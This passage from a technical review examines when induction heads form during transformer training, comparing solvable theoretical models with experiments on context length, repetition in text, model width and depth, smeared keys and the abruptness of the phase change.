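Zucchet and colleagues approximate these equations near the starting point and obtain a plateau proportional to √d × T, multiplied by a logarithm of the same quantity. The logarithm comes from the approximation. If we keep the exponential in α, dividing one equation by the other gives Δa = w²/2, and the plateau ends after about

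√(π/2) × √d × T ≈ 1.25 × √d × T.

In their simulations, the time until the loss has fallen by 80% follows 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49, which is within about 10% of this estimate for sequences of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

The delay is thus proportional to context length when the model has one attention pattern to learn, as it is in the 4-gram model.

Repetition shortens the plateau, both within a sequence and across sequences. If the relevant vector appears r times in the sequence, always at the same positions, untrained attention already gives it r times as much weight, so T/r replaces T in the formula. If one particular vector is the relevant one with probability p throughout training, the plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p² × d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5. The model quickly learns how to transform this common vector, which increases attention to the right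 position and speeds up learning for all other vectors. The advantage is temporary because the model sees the other vectors less often and takes longer to finish learning them.

### Transformers on the synthetic tasks

Zucchet and colleagues then trained small transformers, using Adam in most experiments. They made the regression task harder by putting the relevant token at a random position and marking it with an extra input. They also trained four-layer transformers on associative recall, which needs an induction head. The input is a list of K key–value pairs from a vocabulary of V tokens, followed by one of the keys, and the model has to output that key's value. They counted the updates needed to reach 5% accuracy.

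The table lists the exponents they fitted to the length of the plateau.

| Model and task | Optimizer | Exponent on length | Exponent on dimension or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, regression | gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| One layer, one head, regression | plain gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| One layer, one head, regression | Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Two layers, four heads, regression | Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
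| Regression with the relevant token in a fixed place | Adam | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Four layers, four heads, associative recall | Adam | 2.25 (pairs) | 0.79 (vocabulary) |

Longer sequences delay learning in every row, but the size of the delay depends heavily on the optimizer. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam roughly halved the exponent on sequence length and made learning almost a hundred times faster on the hardest versions of the task. With Adam, a tiny gradient on a plateau doesn't necessarily produce a tiny step, so there is little reason to expect an exponent derived from gradient flow to apply unchanged to language models.

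On associative recall, doubling the number of pairs made the plateau 4.8 times as long, while Muşat and colleagues predict a fourfold delay. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent. They did not test this idea, but the solvable models support it, since completing the first layer in advance removes one power of K. The two patterns also formed at the same time in Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, one in the third layer and the other in the fourth.

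The exponents 2.25 and 2 probably agree so closely partly by chance, because the theory describes gradient flow while the experiment counts Adam updates. Zucchet and colleagues also tuned the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, because tasks with many pairs or large vocabularies needed smaller rates. A smaller rate usually means more updates, so some of the measured growth may come from the tuning. For both reasons, the exponent is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

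Here too, repetition sped up the formation of the induction circuit, by up to four times when the queried key appeared several times in the context and by up to two times when two keys were queried more often than the rest across training. Both speedups were measured on test data without repetition. However, too much repetition led to worse strategies. When the queried key appears at least twice, the model can pick the most frequent value in the context without matching anything.

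### The same comparison in language models

The Georgetown regression gives an exponent of −0.62 on context length when Aoyama and colleagues count updates, and 0.38 when they count training tokens. If context length had no influence on learning, the phase change would always come after the same number of updates, and the token exponent would be 1 because longer contexts put more tokens in each update. An exponent of 0.38 therefore means that longer contexts help, so the result doesn't agree with the theory even though the phase change comes after more tokens. Associative recall has a token exponent of about 3.25.

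Updates are the fairer measure of time for this test, because gradient-flow time is proportional to updates at a fixed learning rate and the transformer experiments on synthetic tasks also count updates. Measured this way, longer contexts sped up emergence instead of delaying it as predicted. With 16 sequences per update, lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens cut the number of updates before emergence from 20,300 to 3,200. A quadratic delay would have made it 256 times larger, so the prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1,600. The warm-up lasts more updates when each one contains fewer tokens, but allowing for this only reduces the measured speed-up from 6.3 to 5.3 times, which still contradicts the prediction.

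Counting updates still gives long contexts one advantage that gradient flow ignores. Sixteen long sequences contain more tokens than sixteen short ones, so the gradient is less noisy. To remove this advantage, we can hold the tokens per update fixed at M = B × C and lower the batch size as the context grows. The regression then becomes

U ∝ M^(−0.37) × C^(−0.25).

Doubling the context length while halving the batch size keeps the number of tokens per update fixed, so the relative timing is the same whether training is measured in updates or tokens. The phase change still comes 16% earlier with the longer context.

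The exponent of −0.25 is the difference between two estimates, and its interval would run from about −0.41 to −0.09 if their errors were independent. A direct comparison would be better. Aoyama and colleagues' experiment on final loss includes suitable pairs, such as 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 128 sequences of 128 tokens, but the paper reports the emergence points only on a plot.

The predicted delay may also appear in that experiment. In the series with 128 sequences per update and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens, induction heads seem to emerge later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that finding the right token becomes the limiting factor at these lengths, but they say it is unclear whether this is the cause and whether the reversal would appear in other settings.

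### Why the results point in opposite directions

Aoyama and colleagues attribute the contradiction to three things that change together when a language model's context grows. Each update covers more tokens, natural text contains more repeated word pairs, and the induction head has more places to search. They think the first two effects dominate in natural text, while the synthetic task isolates the third. This explanation rests on several premises with uneven evidence.

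| Feature | Synthetic recall task | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Useful matches in the context | one, unless the task adds repetition | more as the context grows |
| Positions that count in the loss | only the last | all |
| Tokens that can distract the head | more as the context grows | more as the context grows |

The benefit of more tokens per update has the best support, because larger batches make induction heads emerge after fewer updates even when the context length stays the same. Gradient-flow theory doesn't cover this benefit. The loss is an average over positions, so adding positions makes the gradient estimate less noisy but doesn't by itself make the average gradient stronger.

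Training on every position also means that early predictions face fewer distractors. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the prediction at position 20 can draw on only 20 tokens. The first 64 positions pose the same problem as a 64-token context, and they make up one sixteenth of the loss. If the later positions neither helped nor hurt, gradient flow would take 16 times as long as with the 64-token context. In the synthetic task, which trains only the last position, the quadratic law makes it 256 times as long. Training on every position could thus remove one of the two powers of context length, but it couldn't by itself turn the delay into a speed-up.

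Natural text becomes more repetitive with length. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair in 64-token sequences, compared with 6.3% in 1,024-token sequences. With 16 sequences per update, this means about 12 useful examples per update at the shorter length and 1,000 at the longer one. The direct test did not show that these extra examples make induction heads emerge earlier.

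No experiment has isolated the effect of distractors in natural text. One could train two models on the same 1,024-token sequences, with the same tokens per update and trained positions, but let each position in one model attend only to the previous 64 tokens. The restricted model would lose some useful matches along with the distractors, so a second experiment should hold repetition fixed. Aoyama and colleagues have a generator that produces text with a chosen amount of repetition, but they used it only with 64-token contexts. Running it at several lengths with the same tokens per update would show whether distractors alone delay emergence. The corresponding synthetic test would ask for the value of every repeated key instead of only the last one. If the explanation is right, the exponent of 2.25 should fall.

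### Changing only the amount of repetition

To separate repetition from context length, Aoyama and colleagues cut web text into chunks and selected them so that between 30% and 100% contained at least one repeated pair, keeping batch size and context length fixed. They did not edit the text, since inserting or deleting pairs would have broken its syntax. This method only works with short chunks, because almost every natural chunk of 1,024 tokens contains a repeated pair.

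At 30% repetition, no induction heads formed. Among the other settings, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster after emergence (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002) and reach a higher final value. The emergence point didn't shift significantly (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when induction heads emerge, and the amount of repetition determines how fast they strengthen.

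The conclusion about timing is weaker than the one about strength. A correlation of −0.64 over seven models isn't close to zero, and its sign means that emergence tended to come earlier with more repetition, as the synthetic experiments would suggest. The manipulation was also modest, so a small shift in timing could have gone undetected. Raising the share of useful chunks from 40% to 100% multiplies it by 2.5, while lengthening the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens multiplies the share of useful tokens by about 5.

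The two experiments also vary different kinds of repetition, so the fourfold speed-up on the synthetic associative recall task doesn't contradict the lack of a significant shift in language models. In associative recall, every training sequence already requires an induction head, and repeating the queried key gives that head more correct places to attend to. In the web-text experiment, repetition changes how many sequences contain anything for the head to learn from.

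### How often tokens return, and how reliably pairs repeat

For a finer test, Aoyama and colleagues split repetition into two measures. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that appeared earlier in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as in an earlier occurrence.

If each word is one token, three of the ten tokens in "the cat saw the dog and then the cat ran" have occurred before: the second "the", the third "the" and the second "cat". The frequency is therefore 3/10. Only the third "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier occurrence ("cat"), so the reliability is 1/3. Their product, 1/10, is the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair.

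They trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens on artificial text, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The generator picks each word according to how often it follows the previous one in web text, and imposes the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of every sequence. The final prefix-matching scores divide the grid into a region where induction heads form and one where they don't. The fitted boundary, where the predicted score passes one half, is

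reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Reliability matters more than frequency for whether induction heads form. At a frequency of 0.1, reliability has to be at least 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.9, it has to be at least 0.16. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the two values swapped, although the same share of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. When reliability is low, returning tokens are usually followed by something new, so a head that copies the old continuation is usually wrong.

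However, the boundary doesn't transfer to natural text. The table gives the average values Aoyama and colleagues measured in web text and the reliability the formula requires at that frequency.

| Context length | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2,048 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

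Web text falls short of the boundary at every length, yet models trained on it form induction heads at 64 tokens and above, probably because some of the text is far more repetitive than average. At 64 tokens, reliability varies between sequences by more than its mean. In real text, a name may also return many times with the same continuation while other words almost never do, whereas the generator applies the same rates to all tokens. Text from the Pile, on which the Pythia models trained, is well above the boundary even at 64 tokens, with a frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35.

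The boundary also moves with other properties of the data. Aoyama and colleagues repeated three settings of the grid with nine artificial languages. When the next word didn't depend on the current one, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed some copying. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in only one of the nine languages. That language had very uneven word frequencies, as natural language does, and its words fell into groups that behave alike.

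These experiments measure whether induction heads form by the end of training, not when they form. Aoyama and colleagues note that the generator's smaller vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would probably shift the emergence points anyway.

### The shortest context that works

The quadratic law predicts the fastest emergence at the shortest contexts, but on web text the models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens never formed induction heads, and at 32 tokens the heads were very weak at best. Raw scores are misleading at such short contexts because a head with only four tokens to choose from gives the right one a quarter of its attention by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score has to exceed 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 at the three shortest lengths to be distinguishable from chance at the 1% level, and none of the three models exceeded its threshold.

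The shortage of repeated token pairs is a likely cause. More than 95% of natural text chunks of 16 tokens or fewer contain no repeated pair, and in 16-token chunks only about one token in a thousand completes a repeated pair.

The limit doesn't seem to come from the transformer itself. Tom Lieberum reported in his comment on the 2022 study that a context of 4 tokens can be enough on synthetic data. Four tokens is the shortest context that can contain the whole pattern, a pair of tokens followed by the same pair, and synthetic data can include that pattern in every sequence.

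## Width and depth

The solvable models predict that neither extra width nor layers beyond the second should delay induction heads. The measured timing broadly agrees, but width and depth increased together across most of the measured models, so their timing tests the two predictions only in combination. The depth prediction rests on the induction circuit needing only two layers, and one experiment from 2022 tests it directly. The width prediction depends on how the learning rate and starting weights change with model size, which the solvable models leave out.

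### Why width drops out of the item–label model

The delay that Muşat and colleagues derive doesn't depend on D, the number of entries in each item or label vector, because they assume that all these vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The queried item matches itself with a score of exactly 1 and everything else with 0, and any dimensions beyond the required 2K go unused. This assumption removes the interference between vectors that extra width would reduce, so the model cannot show an effect of width.

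They justify the assumption partly by letting D grow very large, since two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√D. This overlap matters most at the start of training, when the signal is weakest. The untrained first layer gives the last label an average of 2K − 1 earlier vectors, only one of which is its own item. The others overlap slightly with the queried item, and together they add noise about √(2K/D) times as large as the signal, so the two are about equal at D = 2K. In a narrower model the noise is larger, but its sign varies from sequence to sequence, so a large batch averages much of it out. By this rough estimate, a width well below the context length could delay the induction head when batches are small. Language models learn their token vectors instead of drawing them at random, so the estimate may not carry over.

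The item–label model has one head per layer, so it doesn't predict how the number of heads affects timing. In Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, the plateau lengthens with the dimension of the data vectors, so their power law doesn't predict an effect of model width either.

### How scaling rules decide the effect of width

Each layer of a network adds up the contributions of many units. Doubling the width doubles the number of terms in the sum, so the developer has to decide how to shrink the weights and change the learning rate to compensate. The effect of width on the timing of the phase change depends on these choices.

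The output of a network with a single hidden layer of m units can be defined as the sum of the units' contributions divided by some power of m. If all weights start at a size that doesn't depend on m, two choices of that power lead to well-defined behaviour under plain gradient descent as m grows.

| | Neural tangent scaling | Maximal update scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output | sum divided by √m | sum divided by m |
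| Learning rate | the same for every m | proportional to m |
| Change in one unit per update | about 1/√m | the same for every m |
| Change in the output per update | the same for every m | the same for every m |

Under neural tangent scaling, each unit's gradient in a layer of m units contains the factor 1/√m, so each unit moves by about 1/√m. These m small movements, multiplied by the 1/√m in front of the sum, add up to a change in the output that doesn't shrink with m. A very wide network therefore learns although no single unit changes noticeably. Under maximal update scaling, the gradient contains 1/m and the learning rate cancels it, so every unit still moves noticeably however wide the network is. Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed a general form of this rule, called µP, that covers transformers.

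Forming an induction head requires large internal changes, because its attention has to go from nearly uniform to sharply peaked. Under neural tangent scaling, these changes shrink as models widen, so the phase change should come later in wider models, and an infinitely wide model would never reach it. Under µP, the output is an average over many units that all keep learning. Random differences between units matter less as width grows, and the training curve approaches a limit. If the limiting model forms induction heads after some number of updates, all sufficiently wide models should form them after about the same number.

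Adam needs a different rule because it changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. One update can therefore change the output of a unit that sums over m inputs by up to m times the learning rate, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/m to keep that change constant. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, give an equivalent rule for transformers. They scale both the weight matrices and Adam's learning rate by 1/√width, so the effective change in each weight scales as 1/width.

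If every width used the same Adam learning rate, wider models would change faster internally and might reach the phase change after fewer updates. At the extreme, the number of updates would fall in proportion to width. Aoyama and colleagues used one learning rate for all three of their GPT-2-style sizes, but the widths differ too little for this to matter much. Olsson and colleagues' model details for the 2022 models do not include peak learning rates, so readers cannot tell which scaling rule, if any, those models followed.

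### Whether real transformers behave like the wide limit

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical width behave like infinitely wide ones. They trained transformers under µP on the text datasets C4 and Wikitext-103, widening the models by enlarging the attention heads and keeping the number of heads fixed. Early in training, the loss curves of different widths overlapped. Later the narrower models fell behind, the narrowest first. Attention patterns also became nearly identical as width increased. In small networks trained on a simple task, loss curves matched across widths under µP but not under standard scaling.

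How wide a model has to be to approximate the wide limit depends on the task and the length of training. For an easy image task, a width of 128 was enough for a full pass through the data. One pass through Wikitext-103, about 100 million tokens, required widths of around 4,000. Five of the six full-scale 2022 models are narrower than that, and they reached the phase change only after billions of tokens. The wide limit therefore doesn't explain why a model of width 512 changes at about the same time as one of width 5,120. However, a narrow model can have a higher loss than a wide one throughout training and still show its loss bump at the same point.

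Vyas and colleagues list the emergence of induction heads as a phenomenon the wide limit might explain, but they don't measure it in their main text. They also caution that their evidence concerns a fixed amount of training. That evidence doesn't cover an event that occurs later in training as models widen.

A plateau could produce such a drift if the parts of the circuit start at random values that scale as 1/√width. The table applies the waiting times of the simple product model to the narrowest and widest full-scale models. In the product model, each part grows in proportion to the product of the others.

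| Parts still missing | Wait at width 512 | Wait at width 5,120 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 22 | 71 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 256 | 2,560 | 10 |

The limiting equations of Bordelon and colleagues suggest that attention avoids this problem under µP. Attention scores start closer to zero in larger heads, with a spread of about one over the square root of the head size. But training pushes each key towards the queries it should match, and the size of this push doesn't vanish as the heads grow, so the scores can leave zero at a speed that doesn't depend on width. Similarly, the circuit forms in the item–label model even though its weights start at exactly zero. Bordelon and colleagues don't solve their equations for an induction task, so it is plausible under their theory, but not yet derived from it, that the phase change happens at the same point in training at every width.

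### Larger heads or more heads

The width of a standard transformer is the number of heads per layer times the head size, which is the number of entries in each head's keys and queries. Bordelon and colleagues show that widening a model by adding heads leads to a different limit than widening it by making each head larger.

When head size grows and the number of heads stays fixed, all heads in a layer train identically under µP, so the layer behaves as if it had a single head. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 updates, the variation in attention between heads fell as one over the square of the head size. The heads stayed different under the usual scaling, which divides attention scores by the square root of the head size instead of the head size itself. But Bordelon and colleagues prove that this scaling has no stable limit under gradient descent, because the gradients grow without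 bound after two or more updates.

Collapse to a single head would not prevent induction, because the circuit needs one attention pattern in each of two layers, and the item–label model forms it with one head per layer. But it would stop a layer from performing a second function at the same time.

If the number of heads grows while their size stays fixed, each head still follows its own random course, and only their combined effect becomes predictable. The full-scale 2022 models grew in this way up to 24 layers, from 8 to 48 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each. The 40-layer model has 40 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. Some heads in this family are local and can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, so not all of them can copy from far back.

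By a rough calculation, more heads should bring an earlier start, but how much earlier depends on how many parts of the circuit are missing. Suppose that each of H heads develops its own copy of a circuit with two missing parts, and that the heads' outputs add. Each part x grows as dx/dt = x, as it would with a single head, but the total output is H × x². The output reaches 1 when x reaches 1/√H, so the wait is (ln H)/2 shorter than with one head. From a starting value of x = 0.01, the wait is 3.6 units of time with 8 heads and 2.7 with 48, about a quarter less. With three missing parts, going from 8 to 48 heads shortens the wait by less than 2%, because nearly all the time passes while the parts are still tiny. A scaling rule that divides the sum over heads by H and raises the learning rate to match removes the gain in both cases.

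Aoyama and colleagues date emergence by the best head in the model, which adds a small bias in the same direction. The best-initialized of a thousand heads probably starts ahead of the best-initialized of sixteen, even if a typical head forms no sooner.

### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford and colleagues' *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), which Aoyama and colleagues cite, proves that a transformer needs at least two layers to solve the task unless it is exponentially wide.

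A counting argument explains such a requirement. Suppose K item–label pairs are followed by a query, and the queried item moves from one pair to another while all the labels stay in place. In a one-layer model, the label positions affect the output only through weighted sums, and each term depends on the label, its position and the query. Moving the item changes none of these terms but changes which label is correct, so the sums must contain every label at once, in a form that the rest of the model can decode.

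If the labels come from a vocabulary of V tokens, storing K of them takes K × log₂V bits. Ignoring normalizing constants, a layer with H heads of d entries each, at p bits per entry, can hold at most H × d × p bits. The one-layer 2022 models have 12 heads of 64 entries and a vocabulary of 2^16 tokens. At 16 bits per entry, they could hold no more than

12 × 64 × 16 / 16 = 768 labels,

while their context has room for about 4,000 pairs. A two-layer model only has to identify one token and one match, so the size it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the vocabulary and the context length. The one-layer requirement grows with the context length itself, which is exponentially more.

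The bound allows a one-layer model to handle short lists in principle, but the model would need to pack labels into its sums with almost no waste.

### Removing a part with smeared keys

If the delay depends on the number of parts in the circuit, as in the product model, and not on the number of layers, a model with a shorter circuit should go through the phase change sooner. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key experiment tests this, although they designed it to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning.

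The exact formula for the mixed key at position j is

k_j ← s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1).

Each head learns its own share s between 0 and 1, and the key at the first position stays unchanged. At s = 1 the head is an ordinary one. At s = 0 every later key describes the preceding token, as the previous-token head normally does. In "Helen Pickard left early because Helen", the key at "Pickard" is then the key for "Helen", so the second "Helen" attends directly to "Pickard". At s = 1/2 the first "Helen" and "Pickard" match equally well, and the head copies a blend of the two. Lowering s from there improves the prediction, so training has a gradient to follow.

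Olsson and colleagues built one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, with the same width, number of heads and training as their other small models. They reasoned that if induction heads produce most of the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model should now go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If several mechanisms contributed, some of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did go through the phase change, and the two-layer models did so earlier than usual. They report no second jump at the usual time. They refer to "two-layer and larger models" when describing the result, but present only the one-layer and two-layer sizes.

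The outcome fits the item–label model, in which an untrained first layer gives the last label only 1/(2K − 1) of its own item. If smeared heads start at s = 1/2, every label position has half of the right key from the first update, and initial growth is about K times as fast. A previous-token head that is complete before training starts gives a speedup with the same power of K.

The experiment confirms the direction of this prediction but not its size. Olsson and colleagues plot the shift but give no figures for its timing, and the long warm-up would make a large reduction in gradient-flow time look much smaller in tokens. They rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, since induction may be only part of the phase change in a large model. Smeared keys could also help a head in other ways, such as by letting it respond to pairs of tokens. But in-context learning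 and induction heads shifted together, which favours the shorter circuit as the explanation.

The experiment allows a stricter test of whether circuit length or layer count determines when the phase change occurs. One-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys need the same number of parts for induction. If circuit length determines the timing, both should change at about the same time, and earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. In their text, Olsson and colleagues compare each size only with its ordinary counterpart.

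GPT-2's alternative wiring copies a position instead of a token. It is unlikely to change the prediction much, because it also takes two layers and a similar number of parts. The 2022 models cannot use it, because they don't add position information to the residual stream. Models that can use it have two routes to induction, and smeared keys would shorten only one of them.

### Where induction heads sit in deeper models

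A model with six layers could place its induction heads anywhere from the second layer up. Olsson and colleagues found that the position varies with the kind of model:

- In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer.
- In small models with perceptrons, they sit mostly in the second-to-last layer once the model has five or six layers.
- In the full-scale models they sit relatively earlier, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half.

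Tom Lieberum's candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are mostly in the middle and later layers. One was in layer 21 of the 48-layer GPT2-XL, and another was in layer 12 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters.

The solvable models stop at two layers, so they don't predict any of this. In the last layer, a head's output goes straight to the prediction, with no later layer to interfere. This fits how the solvable models learn, from the output down. In large models, later layers may depend on what the induction heads retrieve. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 7 of the 40-layer model that attends to the matching word in another language during translation but doesn't always directly raise the probability of the right word. They suspect that later layers complete the translation.

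The positions of the induction heads support the circuit-length account in one respect. The circuit in a 40-layer model doesn't span all the layers, so most of them can't be links in a longer chain that has to form first. But induction heads can be replaced during training, as Xu found in OLMoE, so their positions in a trained model don't prove where the first ones formed. Prefix-matching scores are also less sharply divided in the full-scale models than in the small ones, so the number of induction heads counted, and the measured time of their appearance, depend more on the threshold in large models.

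Extra layers could also bring the change forward slightly by giving the circuit more pairs of earlier and later layers in which to form. A two-layer model has one such pair, a six-layer model has 15, and a 40-layer model has 780. The best of 780 pairs at initialization is probably better than a single pair, though the benefit would be small for the same reason as with extra heads.

Theory for very deep models suggests the opposite. Bordelon and colleagues show that each layer's contribution has to shrink as the number of layers L grows. Dividing it by √L gives a stable limit, but the weights inside each layer stop changing. With this rule, if the heads also become very large, attention remains a plain average throughout training, which would rule out induction heads. Dividing by L lets attention learn, but training starts more slowly. In their vision transformers, a 64-layer model's loss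 fell more slowly at first than a 4-layer model's, although the learned features were similar by the end.

A delay predicted in the limit of infinite depth is weak evidence for a delay at 24 or 40 layers. If each of L layers adds only about 1/L of the total change, a single pair of heads has little influence, and induction would have to be spread over many layers. Trained models don't spread it out this way; Xu counted only three strong induction heads in OLMo 1B.

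### What the trained models have tested

The table shows how width, depth and the number of heads vary within each family. The Pythia rows list pairs of models with the same number of layers and heads but different widths.

| Models | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2022 models | 1 to 6 | 768 | 12 | depth |
| Full-scale 2022 models | 4 to 40 | 512 to 5,120 | 8 to 48 | neither |
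| GPT-2 style, Aoyama and colleagues | 2, 12 and 24 | 768 to 1,024 | 8, 12 and 16 | mostly depth |
| Pythia, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters | 24 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 16 | width |
| Pythia, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | 32 | width |

The effect of depth has been tested better than that of width. Olsson and colleagues report no drift in timing among the small 2022 models with two to six layers, and the GPT-2-style models of Aoyama and colleagues extend the range to 24 layers. The interval for the exponent on model size in their regression is −0.130 to 0.125, which means the 350-million-parameter model would need at most 22% fewer or 28% more updates than the 50-million-parameter one. Between these two models, the number of layers grows twelvefold and the width by only a third. If the difference in width has no effect, the exponent on depth lies within about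 ±0.10. This is only a rough guide, because the regression's interval depends partly on the Pythia models, but it agrees with the prediction that extra layers make little difference.

The full-scale 2022 models limit the sum of the width and depth exponents to ±0.3, or to ±0.6 on the looser reading of their snapshots. Subtracting the depth exponent, which is within ±0.1, leaves a width exponent within ±0.4 or ±0.7. Both ranges rule out a phase-change time proportional to width, but only the narrower one rules out growth with the square root of width, which is roughly what the product model gives for three missing parts.

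These limits are for time measured in training tokens. If the full-scale models changed while their learning rate was still rising, the limits in gradient-flow time are nearly twice as wide, about ±0.7 and ±1.3. The wider limits would allow even a time proportional to width. The subtraction also assumes that two laboratories' models follow the same law, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The Pythia pairs should give a cleaner test, but the published checkpoints are too far apart to date the phase change precisely enough. Width differs by a factor of 2 in one pair and 1.6 in the other, and the checkpoints nearest the change are at updates 512 and 1,000. Even if the time of the change were proportional to width, both models in a pair could change between those two checkpoints. Comparing how far the prefix-matching scores have risen by update 512 would be more informative than comparing dates,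 because the change has just begun there in the 1-billion-parameter model that Xu measured.

Bordelon and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one needed here, but for another purpose. They started from a small language model with 4 layers, 8 heads per layer and 8 entries per head, and trained variants on C4 for 10,000 updates with Adam. They varied one dimension at a time, up to 128 heads, 128 entries per head or 64 layers. More heads lowered the loss under both µP and the usual scaling of attention scores. Larger heads helped about as much as more heads under µP and substantially more under the usual scaling, while more layers gave little or no benefit. The main text reports losses and internal similarities but no measure of induction. The loss stayed near 5 nats, so it is unclear whether any of the models had reached the phase change.

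### An experiment that would separate the two

Training a grid of models could settle the question with modest compute. The grid would combine widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 with depths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, keeping batch size, context length and data fixed. The warm-up should end well before the phase change. Training three seeds per configuration would measure the variation between runs, which Aoyama and colleagues found to be between 2% and 16% for a small model. Saving checkpoints at update counts 5% to 10% apart would locate the emergence point with a precision similar to that variation.

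The two-layer row alone would test most of the predictions about width. Apart from the embedding table, its models would have between 1.6 million and 400 million parameters. Runs could be short, since the 50-million model changes after 53 million tokens at a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens. The predicted differences between the narrowest and the widest model are large enough to measure:

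| What sets the timing | Updates at width 4,096 relative to width 256 |
|---|---|
| Wide limit under µP | about the same |
| Random starting size, two missing parts | 1.5 times as many |
| Random starting size, three missing parts | 4.2 times as many |
| Same Adam learning rate at every width | as few as one sixteenth |

An experiment on width should include one set of runs that follows µP and another that uses the same learning rate for every model. With only one of these rules, a difference in timing could come from either the width or the rule. The experiment should also widen the model in two ways, by adding heads of a fixed size and by enlarging a fixed number of heads. Repeating the runs with larger batches would show whether narrow models form induction heads later only because interference between their vectors makes the gradient noisy.

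For depth, the most useful addition would be models that start with part of the circuit in place. One first-layer head could have the idealized previous-token pattern of Adam Scherlis's group from the first update. Like smeared keys, this would remove the need to learn that part of the circuit, but it would not change how the other heads compute their keys. If circuit length sets the delay, models of every depth should then form induction heads earlier by about the same factor. If the speedup shrank steadily with depth, something else would have to be delaying the change in deeper models.

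## How abrupt the change is

Plots of training make the formation of induction heads look sudden, but any change looks sudden if the axis is long enough. Comparing models requires a measure that doesn't depend on the plot, such as the length of the change divided by the time before it starts:

relative duration = (end − start) / start.

A change that lasts from update 1,000 to update 1,100 has a relative duration of 0.1, and so does one that lasts from 10,000 to 11,000. A smaller number means a sharper change. A change with a relative duration of 1 ends at twice the update where it started, so it spans one doubling on a logarithmic axis.

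Olsson and colleagues' main text places the change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which gives a relative duration (the window's length divided by its starting point) of 1. Their full-scale models trained for at least 137 billion tokens, so this window fills less than 2% of a linear axis and looks like a step. On a logarithmic axis from their first snapshot, at update 32, to update 131,072, it fills a twelfth of the width. Their other window, 1 to 3 billion tokens, has a relative duration of 2. Each window has to contain the changes of several models, so both relative durations are upper limits for a single model.

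The numbers also depend on whether time is measured in tokens or in gradient-flow time. Under plain gradient descent with a linear warm-up over 1.5 billion tokens, the two windows have relative durations of 1.4 and 5.8 in gradient-flow time. The warm-up makes the wait relatively shorter in gradient-flow time than in tokens.

### Why the wait matters more than the jump

The simple product model, in which each part of a circuit grows in proportion to the product of the others, shows where the abruptness comes from. In the table, the change starts when the product reaches 10% of its final value and ends when it reaches 90%. All parts start at the same size ε.

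| Missing parts | Wait, ε = 0.01 | Length of the change | Relative duration, ε = 0.01 | Relative duration, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |

The change takes about 2 units of time in every row, and only the wait before it differs. A circuit with three missing parts therefore looks far more abrupt than one with two, although it forms no faster once the change starts.

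Attention adds another source of abruptness. Gautam Reddy's 2023 paper on abrupt learning in an in-context classification task traces the sudden drop in loss to nonlinear steps that are nested inside one another and learned in sequence. His three parameters set the attention scores directly and match the three in the item–label model of Muşat and colleagues, so the equations of that model can illustrate the nesting. There α sets h, the label's attention to its own item, through one softmax, and the product of β and h sets A, the query's attention to the correct label, through another. With K = 100 pairs and β fixed at 8, equal steps in α have very unequal effects:

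| α | h | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Raising α from 0 to 3 has almost no effect, but raising it from 3 to 6 achieves half of the task. So even if α grew at a constant rate, the loss would stay flat and then fall.

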